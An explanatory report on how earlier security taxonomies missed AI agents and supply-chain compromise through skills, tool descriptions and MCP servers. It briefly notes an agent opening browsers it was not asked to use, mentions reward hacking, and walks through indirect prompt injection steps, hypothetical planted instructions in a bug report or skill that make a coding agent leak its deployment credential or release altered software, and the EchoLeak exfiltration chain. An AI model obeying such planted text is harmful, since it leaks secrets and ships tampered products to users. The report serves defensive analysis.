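# Agentic AI and supply-chain compromise as risk categories missing from earlier security taxonomies

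## Security taxonomies, AI agents and supply chains: the terms needed

A security taxonomy sorts threats, attacks or failures into named categories by a stated criterion. Security teams use taxonomies to compare incidents across organizations and to check that a review has not skipped a whole kind of problem. The taxonomies that researchers and standards bodies wrote for machine learning before 2025 deal mostly with a model's training data, the inputs people feed it and the information it leaks. They covered AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with real permissions, little or not at all. They also had little on supply-chain compromise of such agents, in which harm comes through a component made by someone else that the agent may pick up while running.

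How serious that gap is depends partly on what the words mean, and people in security do not use them consistently.

### Threat, vulnerability, attack, incident, risk

Suppose a small software company has never changed the default administrator password on its build server, the machine that turns its source code into the finished product.

The possibility that somebody could break in and alter a product is a *threat*. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a paper for Microsoft's own developers, defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. An unchanged default password is a *vulnerability*, which *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) defines as a weakness that allows unauthorized action. Howard and Longstaff divide vulnerabilities by origin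 into design, implementation and configuration flaws. A design flaw would exist even if the programmers made no mistakes, an implementation flaw is a mistake in building a sound design, and a configuration flaw is a mistake in setting up the system. They list default passwords as an example of a configuration flaw.

An intruder who looks up the password, logs in and edits the build script has carried out an *attack*, which Howard and Longstaff define as "a series of steps taken by an attacker to achieve an unauthorized result". "Unauthorized" means that the owner or administrator has not approved it, so the same login would not be an attack during a security test that the company had ordered.

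*Incident* is the least settled of these terms. Howard and Longstaff define it as a group of attacks linked by who carried them out, how, why, where and when, so four nights of break-ins by one intruder would make one incident. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a broader definition in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which includes any occurrence that unlawfully puts information or systems in actual or imminent jeopardy, and any violation of security policy. The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires that harm actually occurred. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) adopts the OECD definition as background for its work on reporting attacks on agents. Because much of the evidence about agents comes from researchers' demonstrations, this report calls an attack *realized*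 if it harmed a real party and *demonstrated* if it was only shown to work.

*Risk* adds a judgement of how serious the danger is. The most common definition in NIST's glossary entry for the term makes it a function of how bad an event would be and how likely it is. The unchanged password is a large risk on an internet-facing server that builds software for hospitals, but a small one on a test machine in a locked room.

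Usage of these terms varies. NIST's glossary entry for *threat* collects more than twenty wordings from the institute's own and related publications, and one of them, "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", describes half of what the other entry calls risk. The distinction between a threat and an attack matters a great deal for agents, because a threat needs no attacker. If an agent misreads a request and wipes a database, a threat has materialized without an attack. The event is also an incident in NIST's sense if it broke a security policy. Even a complete taxonomy of attacks would not include such an event.

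### What a taxonomy is for, and how to test one

Howard and Longstaff had a practical problem. The CERT Coordination Center, which the US government set up at Carnegie Mellon University after the Internet Worm of 1988, had years of incident records, and nobody could combine them with other organizations' records because everyone used their own terms. They wanted a common language, and they judged the existing schemes by six tests, drawing on an earlier textbook by Edward Amoroso. The categories should be:

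- mutually exclusive, so that whatever goes in one category does not also go in another;
- exhaustive, so that together they cover every possibility;
- unambiguous, so that it is clear where a case belongs, whoever is classifying;
- repeatable, so that classifying the same case again gives the same result;
- accepted, meaning logical and intuitive enough for general approval;
- useful, meaning that they give some insight into the field.

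Most of the earlier taxonomies reviewed failed. Plain lists of attack types overlap. For example, a virus may contain a logic bomb (code that waits for a set condition before doing damage), and both terms were usually on the list. Real attackers also use several methods at once. The lists also keep growing. Frederick Cohen's had 39 terms in 1995 and 96 two years later, and he wrote that a complete list was impossible. Sorting attacks by result (corruption, leakage, denial of service) avoids most of the overlap but leaves so few categories that knowing an attack's category adds very little information.

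Their own answer was to describe an attack as a path through five columns: the tool, the vulnerability it exploits, the action, the target and the unauthorized result. The entries for the first step of the break-in above are "user command", "configuration", "authenticate", "account" and "increased access". The second step, editing the script, ends with "modify", "data" and "corruption of information". An incident is a set of attacks with the attackers added at one end and their objectives at the other. The tool column includes "autonomous agent", but they meant a virus or worm that an attacker releases, not the agents that companies now run on their own behalf.

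Howard and Longstaff did not expect any taxonomy to pass all six tests, since a taxonomy only approximates reality. Readers can also easily fail a taxonomy unfairly by overlooking the criterion it sorts by. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, lists data poisoning (corrupting the examples that a model learns from) under both availability violations and integrity violations. These headings are attackers' goals, and one technique can serve two goals, so the double listing would be an overlap only if the taxonomy sorted attacks by technique.

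People also use "taxonomy" loosely for documents that do other jobs, but an omission is a fault in itself only in a scheme meant to be exhaustive. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is best known for its Top 10 lists, which rank the risks its contributors consider most pressing. A risk missing from such a list may only have ranked below tenth. MITRE, a US research non-profit, keeps catalogues of what attackers do, ATT&CK for ordinary computer systems and ATLAS for AI. Their entries are tactics, which NIST defines as the highest-level descriptions of an actor's behaviour, and techniques, which are more detailed descriptions within a tactic. The entries are largely based on what people have observed or demonstrated, so a gap may mean only that nobody has documented the behaviour yet. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates the severity of a single flaw from 0 to 10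 and does not classify flaws.

### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and STRIDE

The oldest working division in the field sorts security by the properties a defender wants to keep. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's method, defines three of them. Confidentiality means that data is available only to the people who should have it. Integrity means that only appropriate people change data and systems, and only in appropriate ways. Availability means that systems are ready when needed and perform acceptably. The article adds three properties that concern users and their actions, for a total of six, one for each of the threat types whose initials spell STRIDE. Kohnfelder and Garg had set out those types in 1999.

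| Threat | Property it breaks | At the company with the build server |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An intruder logs in as the administrator |
| Tampering | Integrity | The intruder edits the build script |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee denies having made a release, and no log can settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The customer list leaks |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests stops all builds on release day |
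| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A trainee's account gains administrator rights |

STRIDE is a prompt for threat modelling. A threat model describes one system's assets, possible attackers, entry points and defences, so that people can find what could go wrong. The modeller draws the system as a diagram of processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, and marks the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or control passes between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees. The modeller then goes through the threats that apply to each element. A process is open to all six STRIDE threats, while a data store is open mainly to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. Microsoft used to ask its staff to brainstorm threats without a set structure, and found that some structure worked much better.

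STRIDE is not a very good taxonomy by Howard and Longstaff's tests, because its categories overlap. Hernan and colleagues describe an attacker who removes a salesperson's machine from a list, so that the machine can no longer submit its figures. This could be denial of service, but they call it tampering and advise readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology". Their advice is reasonable if the aim is to find threats, since finding one twice does little harm, but the overlap would be a serious defect in a scheme for counting incidents.

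Two limits that the method's inventors admitted matter more here. Hernan and colleagues concede that nobody can yet show that parts which are each immune to a threat stay immune when combined into a larger system. They also concede that threats often appear only at that point. Kohnfelder and Garg excluded what they called trust abuse from the six types. In trust abuse, a product from a trusted source violates its user's privacy, intentionally or accidentally. A hostile component from a supplier is close to the same thing. The two put trust abuse among the problems that software cannot completely address and that also need policies and procedures.

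One of their examples of elevation of privilege also remained relevant long afterwards. In it, a server with high privileges carries out an operation for a user who has no right to it, because the server fails to act under that user's lower permissions. Such a program is usually called a *confused deputy*, one with legitimate authority that is tricked into misusing it by someone who lacks that authority.

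### What happens inside an agent

In this report, an agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish agents from other AI systems by their pursuit of goals. A conventional system performs a task, often in one exchange, whereas an agent pursues a goal that may take many steps, so a security failure can develop over the whole sequence instead of in a single input and output. They add that these features are not strictly unique to agents but are much more pronounced in them.

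Anthropic's *Agent loop* and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describe the two companies' coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in much the same terms. Around the model sits ordinary software, which Anthropic calls the harness. It supplies access to files and to the command line, checks permissions, loads memory and runs the loop. In outline, one request goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a long text, the context, from the user's request, standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and descriptions of the available tools.
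2. The model reads the context and writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run the company's tests.
3. The harness checks whether its rules allow that action, in some set-ups asks a person, and then carries it out with whatever passwords or keys the tool needs.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and the model reads again, until it writes an answer that asks for no further tool.

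Memory extends the loop across sessions. A note that the agent saves in one session returns in step 1 of a later one, so whatever influenced the note also influences the later session. In step 3, the harness uses credentials that the model may never see, but the model's choices determine what the harness does with them. An agent's *authority* is therefore the sum of the permissions and credentials it can use, whoever they belong to.

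Outsiders can also insert instructions into a model's context. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow the instructions of the text's writer instead of those of the developer or user. In indirect prompt injection, the writer hides the instructions in content that the model reads during a task, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

### How ordinary software reaches a machine

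Almost every program has more than one author. *Terminology*, part of the industry specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), defines a software supply chain as the sequence of steps that results in an artifact, meaning a finished file of some kind. An author writes source code and keeps it in a repository. A build platform fetches the code, along with any other packages it needs, and produces a package that people can install. The platform may also issue a provenance attestation, a signed statement of where and how it built the package and from what source. The author then publishes the package in a registry, such as npm for JavaScript. When a developer requests the package by name, the registry looks up which file the name currently refers to and sends it. The name stays the same from version to version while the file changes, so control over which file the name refers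 to is valuable to an attacker.

Each step has failed at some point. SLSA's examples include SolarWinds, Codecov and a package whose name closely resembled that of the popular tool Browserify. In the SolarWinds case, attackers compromised the build platform and planted a program that added malicious behaviour during each build. In the Codecov case, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location users download from directly. In the event-stream case, the attacker controlled a harmless dependency, a package that other packages build on, and published a malicious version with no matching change in the source code.

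SLSA sorts the threats to a package into nine groups, from a dishonest producer to unsafe use, and applies all nine to each of the package's dependencies, and to their dependencies in turn. A program with ten direct dependencies, each with ten more and none in common, relies on 110 outside packages. With nine groups of threats for each package, there are 990 to consider in addition to those facing the program itself.

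A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed exactly this file, and provenance shows where the file came from. Both will be in order even if the producer meant the package to be malicious, and SLSA states that it does not address such producers. A second limit is that SLSA defines a dependency as an input to a build, while much of what an agent relies on never passes through one. Such a *runtime dependency* is a component or piece of content that the system takes in while it runs, after any review before release. Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that the conditions behind an agent's failure may never have existed during development or testing. *Agentic supply-chain compromise* therefore means harm that reaches an agent through a hostile or altered third-party component, whether the payload is code or plain text.

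### The coding agent used as an example

The company has since changed its password and now gives a coding agent the job of fixing bugs. The agent reads reports from a public bug tracker, where anyone can open an account and post. It connects to the bug tracker, the code repository, the team's chat and the company's cloud host through four servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets AI applications find and call external tools. Each server supplies tool descriptions, which the model reads to learn what each tool does and when to use it.

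The agent also has twelve skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task; Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* gives the example of a skill for verifying a change to a web page. The company's staff wrote three of the skills and downloaded the other nine from a public directory. When a fix needs a new library, the agent installs it and its dependencies from npm. The agent holds a deployment credential, a key that lets it release a new version of the product to customers.

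Strangers wrote the bug reports, most of the skills and nearly all of the packages, and other companies run some of the servers. Text from any of these sources can end up in the agent's context alongside the developer's request, a few steps away from the deployment credential.

Suppose a bug report contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and releases an altered version of the product. Under STRIDE, an analyst could classify this as spoofing, because a stranger's words passed for the user's; tampering, because the product changed; or elevation of privilege, because someone with no right to release software caused a release. Howard and Longstaff's columns fit the action and the result better, but the tool is hard to classify. In 1998 they believed their list of tools was exhaustive. A bug report is not a script or a virus, and the closest entry is "user command". However, they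 defined that as direct input by a user, and the person who wrote this report gave the agent no direct input.

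## What the earlier taxonomies covered and why they stopped there

Howard and Longstaff's columns date from 1998, which helps explain why a bug report containing instructions for a program has no clear place in them. Microsoft, MITRE, OWASP and NIST published their schemes for machine learning more than twenty years later. Supply chains appear in all of those published by March 2025, and agentic systems also appear in some form, so neither risk was entirely missing. But most of the entries were narrower than their headings suggest, and hardly any covered third-party instructions that an agent loads as part of its job.

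### Microsoft's list of 2019

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues from Microsoft and Harvard, sorts 17 failures into two groups. Eleven are intentional failures, in which an attacker tries to make the system misclassify something, to infer private training data or to steal the algorithm. The other six are unintended failures, in which the system produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome without being attacked.

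Four of the eleven attacks come through a supplier or a component. In "attacking the ML supply chain", the attacker alters a model in a public collection, or while a developer is downloading it, and so reaches everyone who builds on that model. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who looked at the collection for Caffe, a neural-network toolkit, and found one model whose hash (a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents) did not match the published one, and 22 models with no hash to check against. In the other three attacks, a training company hides a backdoor in a customer's model (behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present), a provider recovers the customer's private training data, and an outsider exploits an ordinary software bug in a library the system uses.

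The 2019 list included supply-chain compromise, but in those entries the supplier always delivers a model, a training service or conventional code.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked whether each attacker breaks access rules in the usual technical sense. They concluded that the attacker does so in the four attacks above but not in the other seven, where the attacker only sends in data or queries as any user might. In another version of the paper, they explain that a trusted party is misusing its access. They then ask whether a repository breaches its duty of care by not checking models for tampering, whether US computer-crime law reaches the attacker, and whether a developer who downloads a bad model in good faith is liable to customers. The company with the coding agent could ask all three questions about the public directory that nine of its skills came from.

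Systems that act appear in the other half of the 2019 list, among the unintended failures. Two of these six failures, "reward hacking" and "side effects", concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In the example of a side effect, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way. These systems do damage by acting, but no attacker is involved. The attacks on the list mostly target systems that label images or translate text. An agent that a stranger steers into releasing altered software fits neither half, because it involves both an attacker and a system that acts.

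A companion guide, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), came closer. It told reviewers at Microsoft to identify every third-party dependency in the model's supply chain, "not just open source software, but data providers as well", and to ask how they verify that each can be trusted. It also told them to list the actions a product could take that would harm customers. The guide compared a tampered model collection to an app store that unknowingly hosts malware. It compared the most serious kind of manipulated input to remote elevation of privilege, the last of the STRIDE threats, because the attacker "is now in control of your model".

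This was good advice, and a reviewer who applied it to the coding agent would have listed its skills, its four MCP servers and its ability to release software. But nothing in the guide suggests that a dependency might be natural-language text.

### MITRE's catalogues

In 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and several other organizations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which later became MITRE's ATLAS. The matrix used ATT&CK's layout, with one column for each tactic, and listed conventional techniques from ATT&CK beside those specific to machine learning.

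ATT&CK already had a technique called Supply Chain Compromise, which covers tampering with software, dependencies, development tools or hardware before they reach the final customer. ATLAS has a counterpart for machine learning, which OWASP cited in 2023 alongside the Microsoft list. An analyst with both catalogues could have classified a malicious npm package that the coding agent installs, because its payload is code and it works as malicious packages did before agents existed. A malicious skill made only of text would have been harder to classify.

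### OWASP's list and its revision

OWASP started from the application instead of the model. For its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, OWASP (2023) assembled nearly 500 experts, including more than 125 active contributors. The group wrote up 43 threats and narrowed them to ten in several rounds of voting.

Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list. OWASP's contributors wrote that the indirect kind makes the model a "confused deputy". In one of their scenarios, a web page causes a model to delete the user's email through a plugin, an add-on that the model can call. That scenario is so damaging because of excessive agency, eighth on the list, which means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should. An earlier OWASP draft already included this entry and advised putting controls in the interfaces that models call rather than relying on models to restrict themselves. OWASP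 therefore named the authority of agents as a risk in 2023, before most companies had any agents.

Two other entries partly cover third-party plugins. The supply-chain entry, in fifth place, deals mainly with outdated packages, poisoned models and poisoned data. It advises developers to use only reputable plugins, includes a scenario in which an attacker supplies a flight-search plugin that produces fake links, and refers readers to the entry on insecure plugin design for more detail. That entry is for people who write plugins. It warns against accepting free text without checks and against assuming that every request comes from the user, and it refers readers back to the supply-chain entry for third-party plugins. A developer who followed both references would have learned to choose reputable plugins and test them for design flaws, which is of limited use against a well-designed plugin whose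 author is hostile.

The revised list for 2025, which OWASP published in late 2024, has no entry on insecure plugin design. Model theft also lost its heading, and entries on leaked system prompts and on weaknesses in the databases that models search came in. In the ranking given in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, supply-chain vulnerabilities rose from fifth to third and excessive agency from eighth to sixth. (SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* puts excessive agency third in the list for 2026.)

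OWASP's guidance still covers plugins, now as part of excessive agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* uses the word "extensions" for what different vendors call tools, skills or plugins, and describes agents that call a model repeatedly and let it choose which extension to use. The entry applies whatever caused the model to go wrong, so it covers both a hijacked agent and one that makes mistakes on its own, which the 2019 list had treated separately. The Japanese translation, *LLM06:2025 過剰なエージェンシー (Excessive Agency)*, lists common triggers, including a malicious or compromised extension and, where several agents work together, a malicious or compromised peer.

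That clause about extensions is the nearest that any of these documents came to agentic supply-chain compromise in the full sense.

### NIST's two editions

NIST published its taxonomy in January 2024 and a thorough revision in March 2025. In the earlier edition, Vassilev and colleagues included two entries for the generative AI supply chain, poisoning and deserialization. Deserialization is the step in which a program turns a stored file back into a working model. Several common formats let a file run arbitrary code at this step, so an attacker can add malicious code to a harmless model and upload it to a public repository. Vassilev and colleagues recommended scanning model files and adopting safer formats.

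The 2025 edition has no deserialization entry. It also drops "source code control", the ability to modify the learning algorithm or the libraries it uses, from the list of capabilities that an attacker of generative AI might have, but keeps it in the list for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast). Vassilev said in a presentation that supply-chain attacks were among the subjects updated for the new edition, but the update removed more than it added on components other than models and data. Vassilev and colleagues mention third-party plugins as a new type of dependency but don't discuss them further in the section. They call all the supply-chain risks critical, then cover only attacks that exploit the "statistical and data-based properties" of machine learning. Data poisoning and model poisoning fit that description, and each gets a subsection.

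Both editions cover text as a payload well. They compare indirect prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text entered as data runs as a database command. In both cases, a system mixes data with instructions. They also describe malicious emails that make a mail assistant send out more such emails, so that the prompt spreads like a computer worm. The attacker needs "resource control", the ability to modify documents, web pages or other resources that the model takes in at run time. NIST therefore recognized that hostile material can arrive while a system is running, but its examples are things the model reads for information.

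The 2024 edition covered agents in a single paragraph, along with plugins and functions. In it, Vassilev and colleagues noted that a model sometimes selects an external dependency "based on a configuration provided in natural language" and then runs its code. If so, whoever writes that text can influence which code runs, though Vassilev and colleagues did not draw this conclusion. The quoted phrase is missing from the 2025 edition, where the agent selects from "a configured set of external dependencies".

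The 2025 edition adds a two-paragraph section on the security of agents. It warns that a hijacked agent could run arbitrary code or take data out of its environment, and describes research on agents as still in its early stages. The section has no identifier for other documents to use, although most of the attacks in the report do. Under supply-chain attacks on generative AI, the index lists only model poisoning.

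### What was absent and what was only narrow

The table sets out what the Microsoft, OWASP and NIST documents had on five points.

| Scheme | Altered models | Third-party tools | Text as payload | Components loaded at run time | Agents' authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, 2019 | Tampering and backdoors | Libraries with bugs | Altered text that causes a mistranslation | No entry | Accidents only, no attacker |
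| OWASP, 2023 | Poisoned models in public marketplaces | Plugins, split between two entries | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Web pages and files; plugins that the model calls automatically | Own entry |
| Vassilev and colleagues, January 2024 | Poisoning, and malicious code in model files | Named in one paragraph | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Documents and web pages | One shared paragraph |
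| OWASP, list for 2025 | Entries on supply chain and on poisoning | Tools, skills and plugins, under excessive agency | Prompt injection, still first | Extensions that an agent chooses as it works | Own entry, ranked higher |
| Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025 | Poisoning only | Named as a dependency, with no attack described | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Documents and web pages | Short section without an identifier |

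Suppose one of the nine downloaded skills contains a sentence telling the coding agent to send its deployment credential to an outside address. The 2019 list has no category for this, since the skill is not a model and has no bug to exploit. Under ATT&CK, an analyst could classify the delivery as supply-chain compromise, but that entry doesn't cover how an English sentence can make an agent leak a credential. OWASP's 2025 list covers more of the attack, since the analyst could use prompt injection for the sentence, supply chain for its origin and excessive agency for the agent's access to the credential.

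The analyst using NIST's 2025 edition would probably choose indirect prompt injection and treat the skill like a hostile web page. The defences Vassilev and colleagues list for this attack include filtering instructions out of third-party data and telling the model to ignore any instructions in that data. An agent that summarizes web pages can still work with these defences, but a skill consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow, so they would make legitimate skills useless too.

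None of the five documents has an entry for components whose legitimate job is to instruct the model, such as skills and tool descriptions. They also have no entry for components that change after someone has approved them. The closest is OWASP's 2023 advice to audit suppliers regularly for changes in their security and terms, but an auditor would do this every few months, and a tool's text can change overnight. The documents also have no entry for agents that find and install new components themselves.

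The earlier taxonomies covered the remaining risks, but narrowly. Their supply-chain entries covered models, data and code, and their run-time entries covered content but seldom components. OWASP had a full entry on the authority of agents, while NIST covered it very little.

These omissions don't breach the taxonomies' own standards, because none was presented as complete. Siva Kumar and colleagues described theirs as a living document, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that their definitions were not meant to be exhaustive, and OWASP limits its list to ten regardless of how many threats there are. But people use these documents as checklists. Microsoft changed its development process across the company on the basis of the 2019 list, and Vassilev's presentation lists making compliance-checking products easier to build as one benefit of the new NIST index. A product built on that index would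 have no item for agent security or malicious plugins.

### Five explanations for the gap

The earlier taxonomies may have stopped where they did because they analysed models instead of the systems around them. Siva Kumar and colleagues defined confidentiality, integrity and availability for the data, algorithm and model of a machine-learning system, which leaves out the deployment credential. NIST's diagram of attacks on generative AI likewise divides the targets of privacy attacks into data and model. OWASP's contributors worked on whole applications, and they had an entry on excessive agency when NIST had only a paragraph. This comparison is fairly good evidence that the choice of what to analyse affected how much attention the authority of agents received. That choice does not explain why OWASP said so little about hostile plugins, since a plugin is clearly part of an application. NIST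 also states that it considers the wider software around a model, including tools, so its intended scope was broader than its entries.

The second explanation is that machine learning used to produce predictions, and a prediction does no harm until someone acts on it. This fits the 2019 list well. In one of its examples, researchers altered 8% of the data behind a model that suggests doses of the blood thinner warfarin, which changed the suggested dose by 75% for half of the patients. A clinician would still have had to prescribe that dose, whereas an agent can act on its output without a person. The explanation does not fit the later documents, whose writers knew that models could send email and run commands. Even in 2019 it was only partly true, because Marshall and colleagues discussed a self-driving car that an attacker tricks into running a stop sign.

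The division of attacks into training and deployment looks like a plausible culprit, but I think the evidence for it is weak.

NIST's supply-chain entries mostly cover training, in the form of poisoned data and poisoned models, while indirect prompt injection falls under deployment. A malicious skill comes from a supplier, like a poisoned model, but takes effect after deployment, like a hostile web page, so an analyst working through the stages in turn could easily miss it. But a taxonomy divided this way can still include attacks that span both stages. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, give an entry to backdoor attacks, which they note require control of data in training and again in use. Siva Kumar and colleagues and OWASP did not organize their lists by stage, but their lists have much the same gap.

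The explanation best supported by the documents is that the taxonomies separate machine-learning attacks from conventional ones. Both editions by Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". The 2025 edition seems to apply this rule more strictly, which would explain why it dropped the deserialization entry, since malicious code in a model file is still a conventional attack.

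Leaving a threat to another field works only if that field covers it. Traditional cybersecurity did cover malicious code, as ATT&CK shows. A malicious skill exploits the way a language model reads, but it reaches the victim through something like ordinary software distribution, so specialists in AI security and traditional cybersecurity could each reasonably regard it as the other's problem. NIST had already noticed a similar gap in January 2024, when it remarked that open-source models and data had typically been out of scope for traditional cybersecurity, and it filled that gap itself. Not every taxonomy separated the two fields. The 2019 list included bugs in ordinary libraries, and the Threat Matrix deliberately mixed both kinds of technique.

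Finally, taxonomies tend to follow published attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues were responding to more than 200 papers published in two years, and they illustrated their entries with examples from the literature. Vassilev and colleagues aimed to classify the "most widely studied and currently effective attacks", and they counted that literature in July 2024. Anthropic didn't release MCP until November 2024, so they had little research on attacks against it to review.

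OWASP's contributors voted on proposals and could list excessive agency ahead of the evidence because the principle behind it, that a program should have no more permissions than it needs, is much older than language models. The late publication of attacks better explains why earlier taxonomies lacked examples than why they missed the idea. NIST's January 2024 paragraph already described models choosing code to run based on natural-language text, and one more sentence could have raised the question of who writes that text.

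## How agents cause harm: hijacking and unprompted errors

Anyone who writes text that an agent reads can influence what the agent does. The amount of harm depends on three properties of the agent that people often confuse. *Capability* is what the model can do. *Autonomy* is how much the agent does before a person checks its work. *Authority* is what the agent's permissions and credentials let it do.

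Suppose again that a bug report contains instructions for the coding agent to release an altered version of the product. If the company takes away the deployment credential, the agent can still write the altered code, but a person has to release it. If the agent keeps the credential but needs approval before each command, the attack works only if a developer approves a harmful command. If the model can't turn a vague instruction into a working release, the attacker has to spell out every step. The harm depends on access, autonomy and capability together, so the company can reduce it by limiting any of them. Limiting capability has a drawback, though, because a weaker model is also more likely to make mistakes with whatever credentials it holds.

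A more capable model can also do more with the same permissions. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find out why a stray scrollbar had appeared on a web page. He suggested looking at the page's software dependencies, then left the room. When he came back, the agent was opening the page in his Firefox browser, and it soon switched to Safari. He had not told it to use a browser and had been fairly sure that it couldn't operate one. No harm resulted. The agent already had permission to run commands on his computer, and the new model used that permission in more ways. Someone who decides how much authority to give an agent based on what the previous model did with it will probably give too much.

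### The confused deputy

Security engineers dealt with misdirected authority long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its own directory, where the statistics file was. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

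Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler can't block all writes to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't just check for the name of the billing file, because that isn't the only sensitive file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the permission. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write.

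The parts of the story correspond closely to those of the coding agent:

| At Tymshare | At the company with the coding agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model and its harness |
| Permission to write in the compiler's directory | The deployment credential |
| Collecting statistics, the reason for the permission | Releasing bug fixes |
| A user who supplies a file name | A stranger who posts a bug report |
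| The name of the billing file | The hidden instructions |
| An operating system that checks the compiler's permission | A cloud host that checks the credential |
| Lost billing records | An altered product |

The agent's case differs from the Tymshare case in two ways that make it worse. The Tymshare user ran the compiler himself, while the stranger only has to leave text where an agent, run in good faith by a developer, will read it. The Tymshare user also controlled only a file name, and the compiler's code fixed what happened to it, whereas a stranger's text can change which action the agent takes.

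Hardy proposed references that both name a resource and grant permission to use it, and that a program cannot forge. (Engineers call such a reference a capability too, in a different sense from the one above.) The compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no reference to it. Similarly, the company could give its agent a reference to a test server but not to the live one, which would limit what a hijacked agent can reach. This would not prevent misuse of permissions the agent needs for its job, because an agent that may release good software can use the same permission to release bad software.

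The problem also arises between agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes a compromised agent that exaggerates its permissions to another agent, which acts on the claim without checking it. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy problem in older software, with natural language in place of system calls.

### Indirect prompt injection, step by step

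Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave indirect prompt injection its name and the first systematic description. A typical attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker puts instructions where an application is likely to pick them up. This could be a web page, a public code repository, an email to the victim, or a piece of text that the victim will copy and paste.
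2. The user makes an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of the page.
3. The application retrieves the content and puts it in the model's context, near the user's request.
4. The model follows the attacker's instructions. These can be very short, because they may only tell the model to fetch a longer set from somewhere else.
5. The model calls tools, sends data to the attacker, gives the user a false answer, or saves the instructions to memory so that they return in a later session.

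Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools. They found that text on a web page could steer the assistant even when the text was invisible to human readers. They also noticed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, since the model could work out the steps. This matters more now that agents can work for hours.

Planted text can cause damage long after it is planted. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, treats inserting an attack and activating it as separate stages, which may involve different components. An investigator who reads only the session in which an agent leaked a file may therefore find nothing hostile in it. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's systems to test them, found that a successful injection into an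 agent's memory did not need to be repeated, because the agent carried it into later sessions by itself.

A model can't reliably ignore instructions from the wrong source because it reads its whole context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Harnesses label the parts that come from the developer, the user and the tools, and training teaches models to give those parts different weight. But the labels are also tokens, and following them is a learned tendency that no other software enforces. A database can receive a command and its data separately, so that nothing in the data can run as a command, but a language model has no equivalent separation. Greshake and colleagues concluded that processing untrusted text is much like executing untrusted code.

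Even if labels showed with perfect reliability who wrote each piece of text, an agent could not use them alone to decide which instructions to follow. A developer might ask the agent to fix a bug described in a stranger's report. If the report includes an instruction to run the tests with a particular option, following it is part of the job. An instruction to turn off a security check first might be a real step in reproducing the bug, or it might be an attack. Whether the agent should follow it depends on what the developer would want.

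### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. Researchers at the company Aim Security found it, and Microsoft fixed it in 2025. The attack combined several small weaknesses:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee, and Microsoft's injection filter let them through.
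2. Later, the employee asked Copilot about a subject that the email mentioned. Copilot's search put the email into the context, along with confidential material.
3. The model followed the instructions and put sensitive material into the web address of an image. It wrote the link in a form that Copilot's link filter missed.
4. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted. The request carried the data to the attacker's server.

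Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes the theft as needing no user interaction, since the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, so the attack was demonstrated but not used against them.

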